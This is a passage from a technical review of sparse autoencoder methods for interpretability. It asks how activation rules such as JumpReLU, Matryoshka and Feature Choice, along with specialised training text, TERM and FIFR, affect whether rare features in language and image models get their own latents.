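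The difficulty is that a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, both the activation and the penalty are constant between jumps, so the threshold has no useful ordinary gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient. The usual version smooths the jump over a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. With $\mathbf{e}$ again standing for the reconstruction error,

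$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{2\,\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}-\lambda}{\varepsilon} & \text{if } |h_i-\theta_i| < \varepsilon/2\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the error contains enough of the latent's direction, the threshold falls and the latent fires more readily. Otherwise the penalty raises the threshold. Inputs outside the window don't affect the threshold.

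For a rare latent, useful inputs seldom fall inside the window. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes JumpReLU SAEs with a window of 0.001. If a feature's strength varies evenly over a range of 1, only one appearance in 1,000 falls inside that window. A feature that appears 800 times in training would give its latent's threshold less than one useful update on average.

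Tokens without the feature can fall into the window much more often. Suppose interference puts the latent's input near the threshold on one token in a million. If the feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, these tokens land in the window 10,000 times as often as tokens with the feature. They then determine the threshold almost entirely, pushing it up until interference seldom reaches it. This makes the latent more accurate if the feature is strong, but if the feature is no stronger than the interference, the latent stops detecting it.

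A badly placed threshold doesn't stop all learning, because the latent's encoder and decoder can still learn from every token on which the latent fires. A wider window would give the threshold more updates but a less exact gradient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a window of 1.0 on artificial data with typical feature strengths of 4 to 5, and saw few dead latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, where it reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same sparsity. As with BatchTopK, this comparison measures average reconstruction, so it doesn't show which rare features JumpReLU learns.

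### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, with its nested dictionaries, changes the loss and can use any of the rules above. In the version Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, the smallest dictionary consists of the first 128 latents, and the next ones of the first 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The loss adds up all four errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \,\in\, \{128,\,512,\,2048,\,4096\}} \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

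where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A latent among the first 128 helps with all four reconstructions, and one after position 2,048 helps only with the last.

This favours common, general features in the early positions. Suppose two features have strength 1, and one is active on a tenth of tokens and the other on one token in 10,000. If the common feature is in the first group and the rare one is in the last, their latents reduce the loss by $4 \times 0.1 + 0.0001$, or about 0.4. If they swap places, the reduction is only about 0.1.

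Both features have a latent in either case, so the nested loss mainly affects the order of the latents and doesn't directly change how rare a feature can be and still get a latent. It could help indirectly, because the early latents must reconstruct the input without the more specific ones, which leaves less opportunity for absorption. Fewer latents may then go to combinations of common features. But 128 latents can't cover thousands of features, which encourages hedging in the smallest dictionary. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

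### Feature Choice SAEs

TopK fixes the number of latents that fire on each token. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE instead fixes how many tokens each latent fires on in a batch, with latent $i$ firing on the $m_i$ tokens where its input is largest. This comes close to setting a target firing frequency for each latent, since $m_i$ divided by the batch size is the share of tokens on which it fires.

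With equal quotas, latents for common and rare features would have to fire equally often. Ayonrinde therefore made the quotas follow a slightly modified form of Zipf's law,

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $i$ is the latent's rank by firing frequency. Fitting this to SAEs for GPT-2 gave an $\alpha$ of about 1 and a $\beta$ of about 6.8. These quotas did much better than equal ones, recovering over 10% more of the language model's performance when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

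Every latent with a quota of at least one token receives a gradient in every batch. Ayonrinde reported no dead latents, even in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents. But a latent also has to fill its quota in batches where its feature is absent. Ayonrinde's batches held 1,536 tokens, and an average of 0.8% of latents fired on each token. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the least active one would get one or two tokens per batch. If its feature occurred once in 10 million tokens, it would fire on thousands of tokens without the feature for every token with it.

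Larger dictionaries make this harder. Giving each of 34 million latents one token in a batch of 1,536 would require about 22,000 latents to fire on the average token. Keeping L0 at 100 would require batches of 340,000 tokens, and the minimum firing frequency would still be almost 30 times the frequency of that rare feature.

Ayonrinde first trained the SAEs with Mutual Choice and added the quotas in a final stage. The first stage included an auxiliary loss for "dying" latents, those in the least active quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. Like AuxK, this loss trains latents on the remaining reconstruction error, but it does so before they stop firing. This could keep a latent from dying while it is still learning a rare feature, but it could also disrupt one that has correctly learned a feature rarer than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde measured reconstruction,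 dead latents and automated explanations, but did not test rare concepts separately.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two-thirds of them belong to trees. In a tree, a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does, and features with the same parent never occur together. The features are also weakly correlated.

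The researchers trained each SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They chose fewer latents than features because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds for each setting. The table compares the SAE types.

| SAE type | Reconstruction | Latents match true features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
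| Plain, with L1 penalty | Poor | Poor | None |
| BatchTopK | Middling | Middling | More at low L0 |
| JumpReLU | Middling | Middling | Few |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Poor | Best | Many at low L0 |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor | None |

The F1 score of about 0.88 mentioned near the beginning is for the Matryoshka SAE. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 or 25. The comparison did not include ordinary TopK.

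When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well. Better reconstruction can therefore come from fitting overlaps between features without finding any new ones, which is a reason to be cautious about the results on language models.

The ranking was stable when the researchers changed the correlations, the depth of the trees or the frequency of all features together. Letting each feature's strength vary widely made more difference, lowering F1 for every type of SAE because weak firings look like interference. The plain SAE then matched the true directions best, and the researchers did not know why. The reason may be that the L1 penalty lets weak activations through while the other rules cut them off, but nobody has tested this explanation.

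The benchmark provides little evidence about very rare features, because even its rarest feature occurs in about one sample in 2,000. The threshold concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet were 500 times as rare as that for the smallest dictionary and 6,000 times as rare for the largest. Average strength also falls only from 5.0 to 4.0 across the benchmark's features, so few are both rare and weak.

The scores also average over latents, so an SAE with perfect latents for the 4,096 most common features would have an F1 of 1 even though it missed the other 12,288.

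### A test with labelled images

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compares TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU on two collections of real images with human labels, one with 312 labels for the appearance of birds and the other with 80 for everyday objects. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained SAEs of 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each label, they looked for up to three latents that together fired on the right images, scored the match, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

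With DINOv2 at the two smallest sizes, 128 and 256 latents, JumpReLU matched the object labels hardly better than an untrained SAE, and it approached the other types only from 512 latents onwards. This looks more like a problem with one configuration than a general weakness, because JumpReLU had no such failure on the same images with CLIP, and it had the highest score of all four types on the bird labels with DINOv2 at 4,096 latents. JumpReLU used the same penalty weight throughout, while the other types had a fixed budget of 32 active latents. The score averages over all labels, common and rare, so it does not show how well each type learned the rare ones.

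Only the example of birds with purple underparts concerns a rare concept. A TopK SAE with 256 latents, trained on CLIP, had no latent for them. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed such a bird. The label's rarity is a plausible cause, but with 312 labels and only 256 latents, some labels had to go without a latent of their own. Klotz and colleagues did not report whether a larger dictionary or another activation rule found the attribute.

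The latents matched to orange upperparts failed similarly, responding to orange birds regardless of which part was orange. A concept can therefore lack a dedicated latent because the SAE has learned only a latent for a broader concept.

Klotz and colleagues also tested the matches by editing images so that only one attribute changed. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP, larger dictionaries, up to 2,048 latents, matched the bird labels better, but their latents responded less reliably to the edits. JumpReLU did not show the same steep decline, so the two rules do differ here, though again only on average.

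### Which rule is better for rare features?

Only two of the comparisons so far relate the choice of rule to known feature frequencies. One is the SynthSAEBench test by Vafaii and colleagues, in which the SAEs had as many latents as there were features. Matryoshka BatchTopK beat ordinary BatchTopK on the rarest quarter of features both before and after the changes to the training recipe. Before the changes, it did so with about 3,500 fewer live latents, so its advantage can't come from having more of them. This is the best evidence that a change in architecture helps with rarer features, but after the changes the two SAEs used different methods for dealing with dead latents.

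BatchTopK and JumpReLU are harder to rank. JumpReLU scored lower than BatchTopK on the rarest quarter of features with the original training recipe and higher with the new one. For these two, the recipe made more difference than the activation rule. The plain SAE was one of the weakest types with 4,096 latents, but at full width it beat the other three under the original recipes. A ranking at one dictionary size may therefore not hold at another, especially if many latents die.

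In the other comparison, Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on random directions, ordinary TopK recovered far more of the features than BatchTopK. This is the opposite of what the argument about crowded tokens suggests. But TopK's advantage was even larger when all features were equally common, so it doesn't come from handling rare features better. It may have more to do with the extreme overlap between the directions.

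No one has compared the rules on features as rare as one in a million tokens. A fair comparison would repeat the search for elements and cities with SAEs that differ only in their rule and have the same L0, training text and number of live latents. If the number of live latents differed, a rule that merely keeps more latents alive would appear better at finding rare features.

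## Can the training data or the objective be changed to favour rare features?

Training an SAE on text where a concept is common can give that concept a latent in a dictionary of ordinary size, if the language model represents the concept. There is less evidence that changing the loss helps.

The study of Claude 3 Sonnet left open whether a concept lacks a latent because it is rare in the SAE's training text or because the model represents it poorly. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text.

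### Same model, different text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used a general dataset of mostly web text, and the other used conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens.

| SAE's training text | Variance explained on chats (L0) | Variance explained on general text (L0) |
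|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81% (57) | 74% (71) |
| General text | 75% (75) | 81% (63) |

Each SAE reconstructed the other's text less well, even though it used more latents there.

The study also tested how well each SAE could reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The general SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it better than a single latent from the chat SAE. Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same model, so a weak representation in the model can't explain the difference.

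Kissane and colleagues then trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with general text, so the text mattered more than which of these two closely related models was used. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effects of text and model by fine-tuning an existing dictionary on either new text or a new model and tracking how its latents change.

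The Qwen experiment covers one small model, with one SAE for each combination. It also doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because chats differ from web pages in many ways. Kissane and colleagues suspect that frequency is the reason, since harmful instructions are much rarer in general text than other mentions of harm.

A September 2024 experiment at Anthropic comes closer to changing the frequency of one topic. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones covered dangerous and illegal items more broadly. When the researchers added synthetic text on the topic to the SAE's training data, it learned more specific latents. The result was preliminary, with no count of the new latents or comparison of different amounts of text. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research series, describes using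 extra biology text in the same way to get better latents for classifiers.

These results show that an SAE's training text can cause it to miss features that the model has. They don't show that the model represents rare concepts as strongly as common ones. A weaker feature has to appear more often to get a latent, and adding text that contains it can make up for its weakness. But extra text can't help if the feature is too weak to outweigh the sparsity penalty, or if the model never learned it.

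### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of a selected collection. The table compares 50 million tokens of each.

| | General text | Selected text |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mentions | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Batches of 4,096 tokens per mention | 244,000 | 2.4 |
| Alive latents needed, by the inverse law | 1 billion | 10,000 |

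The last row assumes that the pattern found in Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for selected text, which nobody appears to have tested. Selecting text also makes other concepts from the same field more common, and they compete for the same latents.

The selected text can be mixed into the general text. If it makes up 1% of the mixture, the concept occurs about once in a million tokens, a thousand times as often as before, while features of general text become only 1% rarer. By the inverse law, a dictionary with a million alive latents would then have about an even chance of containing the concept.

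The difficulty is finding enough examples. Collecting 5,000 mentions of something that occurs once in a billion tokens means searching 5 trillion tokens. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, has roughly 10 billion tokens, so it would contain about ten mentions. Researchers can repeat those ten, but the SAE may then learn details specific to those passages. Synthetic text avoids the shortage, although a latent might depend on the style of the model that wrote it.

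### Finding the right text

*Decoding Dark Matter*, by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, describes a way to build such a collection from a few examples. In the main experiment, they started with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched OpenWebText for related text. They then fine-tuned a general SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they selected. They call the result a specialised SAE.

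They compared several ways of choosing the text. BM25, a standard search formula, finds documents that share distinctive words with the examples. Dense retrieval turns each document into a vector and picks the documents whose vectors are most similar to those of the examples, so it can find related text that uses different words.

A third method, TracIn, estimates whether training on a candidate text $z$ would also help with the examples $z'$:

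$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \nabla\mathcal{L}(z)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z')$$

If the gradients of the SAE's loss on the candidate and on the examples point in similar directions, a small training step that lowers the loss on the candidate also lowers it on the examples. Computing gradients for the whole collection would take a lot of compute, so the researchers first used BM25 or dense retrieval to select 1% of it.

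The test was how well Gemma predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. On physics papers, TracIn gave the best results, followed closely by dense retrieval alone, then BM25, then fine-tuning on all of OpenWebText. BM25 did much worse on a second dataset, which contained physics questions and answers. Repeated training on the original examples also improved results on papers but worsened them on questions and answers, which suggests that the SAE had partly learned the format of the papers.

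These scores are averages, so they could improve without any gain on rare concepts. The more relevant result, mentioned earlier, is that the specialised SAE covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers. To measure coverage, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes as Gemma's next word and checked which tokens appeared on at least one list. Many of the additional rare tokens were physics terms. But a latent can promote a word without detecting the corresponding concept, and a latent that promotes ten different words may not be dedicated to any of them.

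### The Bias in Bios result

The most widely quoted result from *Decoding Dark Matter* is a 12.5-point gain at telling professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier can succeed on that set by detecting gender. The test set has equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

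The researchers trained a classifier on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M. They used SAEs to find the latents that made the classifier depend on gender, then switched those latents off. They made the specialised SAEs by fine-tuning the general ones on 8 million tokens, which they selected using only five example biographies. "Worst group" in the table means the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

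| Latents switched off in | Accuracy, all groups | Accuracy, worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% | – |
| General SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |

The advantage of 12.5 percentage points shrinks to 0.5 once the classifier is retrained. The specialised SAEs are useful here, but the result is weak evidence about rare features, because gender is a common concept. Pronouns and first names occur throughout ordinary text.

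In another version of the experiment, the researchers tested the effect of missing latents by cutting each general dictionary to its first 4,096. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%. Fine-tuning these small dictionaries on the selected text raised it to 78.8%, slightly above the accuracy of the full general dictionaries. A small dictionary can therefore do well on a narrow task if it is trained on suitable text. But the researchers removed latents without regard to frequency, so this result doesn't show how well the method recovers rare ones.

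### Specialised dictionaries in medicine and chemistry

Later studies tried the same idea with more text and larger models. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs for two Gemma 2 models explained 15 to 20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs at the same L0. Some latents were quite specific, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

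O'Neill and colleagues also tested how well a linear formula could predict the reconstruction error from the original activation. If it can predict much of the error, the SAE has probably missed some features that lie along straight directions. The medical SAEs' error was less predictable than Gemma Scope's. They conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features needed for one domain, but this goes beyond their evidence, because they did not measure how many medical concepts had latents or how this varied with frequency. Their SAEs also had the advantage of training on the same kind of exam question.

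A specialised SAE can lose features it learned for other text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the general SAE unchanged, training a small second SAE on the first one's reconstruction error, and adding their outputs. AuxK trains dead latents on the same target, but here the loss is averaged only over text from the chosen domain. A missing feature's weight in the loss therefore depends on how often it occurs in that domain.

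The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B after training on a billion tokens of chemistry text. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, of which about five could fire on each token.

| Method | Variance explained, chemistry | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE only | 0.571 | 0.719 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| 1,024 new latents in the general SAE | 0.726 | 0.714 |
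| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.837 | 0.448 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gives the best result on chemistry and by far the worst on general text. Training a second SAE avoids nearly all of the decline on general text, as does adding new latents to the first SAE and training only those. The choice depends on whether the researchers need the dictionary for anything besides chemistry. In *Domain-specific SAEs*, Drori compared several methods on school and college textbooks and also concluded that the best option depends on the user's needs.

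Koriagin and colleagues looked at five of the new chemistry latents and found nothing similar in the general dictionary. The closest match to a latent for hydrogen chemistry was one for personal relationships. This suggests that the second SAE did find new features. But two of the five latents were for oxygen and hydrogen, which are among the most common elements in text. A better test would be to look for rarely mentioned elements, such as hafnium or thulium.

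Features within a chosen domain also still differ in frequency. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether SAEs for an image model had latents for the body parts of fish. Parts that covered more of the images had more accurate latents, and rare parts were much harder to find. We would expect this pattern from the threshold, though small parts may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

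### Giving more weight to high losses

All of these methods require someone to decide which domain matters. Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM) changes the loss instead, so in principle it could help with rare concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of $B$ tokens. TERM replaces the average with

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

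where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The gradient shows why:

$$\nabla\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \omega_i\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

Each token's weight $\omega_i$ grows exponentially with its loss. For example, a batch of 1,000 tokens might have one token with a loss of 2 and 999 with a loss of 1.

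| Tilt | Weight of the high-loss token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion, which are large enough that the few tokens with the highest loss in a batch, or even a single token, can determine almost the whole update. If a missing rare feature causes the largest loss, the token it appears on gets far more weight than usual. But the tilt doesn't make the feature appear more often, and in batches without it the weight goes to other tokens.

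A high loss can have causes other than rarity. Suppose an SAE fails to reconstruct 5% of every activation's squared length. An activation with a squared length of 400 has an error of 20. One with a squared length of 40 has an error of 2, or 3 if it also contains a feature of strength 1 that the SAE hasn't learned. A strong tilt would train the SAE almost entirely on the longer activation. Rescaling the activations to equal length would fix this problem, but garbled text could still produce a high loss.

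Muhamed and colleagues first tried TERM on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, using SAEs with only 64 latents. TERM lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. They then used it to fine-tune specialised SAEs on physics text. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens these SAEs covered, and the share rose with the tilt. However, the researchers scaled each SAE's total coverage to 1 before comparing them, so an SAE could appear to do better just by covering fewer common tokens.

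TERM also tended to produce latents that fire more broadly. Automated explanations predicted the activity of these latents better than that of latents trained with the ordinary loss. But a broad latent that helps to reconstruct many rare tokens is different from a dedicated latent for one rare concept. Some latents did become narrower, but the example that Muhamed and colleagues give responds to "an", a common word.

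### Averaging over features instead of tokens

A more direct approach is to give every feature equal weight, however often it occurs. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, propose an error measure that does this, called frequency-invariant feature reconstruction error, or FIFR. They first match each true feature to the latent with the most similar direction. For feature $j$, they then compute

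$$r_j = \frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}\lVert \mathbf{c}_{ij}-\hat{\mathbf{c}}_{ij}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i\in I_j}\lVert \mathbf{c}_{ij}\rVert^2}$$

where $I_j$ is the set of samples that contain the feature, $\mathbf{c}_{ij}$ is what the feature adds to activation $i$, and $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_{ij}$ is what the matched latent adds to the reconstruction. FIFR is the average of $r_j$ over all features.

Suppose two features are equally strong, but one is active on half of all tokens and the other on one token in 10,000. If an SAE reconstructs the common feature perfectly and misses the rare one, it explains 99.98% of the total squared strength, but its FIFR error is 0.5 because it has missed one of the two features.

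Wang and colleagues tested FIFR error on artificial data with 32 features in 16 dimensions, using various rank exponents. It was a much better predictor than ordinary squared error of how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

The formula requires the true direction of every feature and its strength on every sample, so it is useful for testing SAEs on artificial data but not for training them on a real language model, whose features are unknown. Giving equal weight to every latent wouldn't solve this, because a missing feature has no latent to weight. The preconditioning methods described earlier have a similar limit, because they speed up learning only for latents that already respond to a feature.

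FIFR also does not count mistaken firings, because it is computed only on samples that contain the feature. A latent that fired at the right strength on every token would have an $r_j$ of zero. This is a serious gap for rare features, where mistaken firings can easily outnumber correct ones. The F1 scores that Vafaii and colleagues averaged over features also weight each feature equally, but they count these mistakes.

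Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka loss so that each latent has its own place in the order, with the most common features first. This gives the last latents the least training, so in one simulation the researchers froze the early latents one by one to let the later ones catch up. The average similarity to the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, where they didn't freeze any latents, the early latents were more consistent between random seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were less consistent. Ordering alone therefore seems to help common features more than rare ones.

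### Using specialised latents on ordinary text

A latent that works well on selected text may be unreliable elsewhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered performed inconsistently on new kinds of data. Koriagin and colleagues found that second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. This reduction almost disappeared with enough training.

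Mistaken firings also matter more in general text, where the concept is rarer. Suppose a latent detects every mention of the once-in-a-billion concept and fires by mistake on one token in 100,000. In the selected collection, where the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, about 10 in 11 firings are correct. In general text, the latent fires by mistake about 10,000 times for each correct firing. Researchers can find this problem by running the latent on ordinary text, where 100 million tokens would give them about 1,000 mistaken firings to read. That sample would probably contain no real mentions, so they would need other text to check that the latent still detects its concept.
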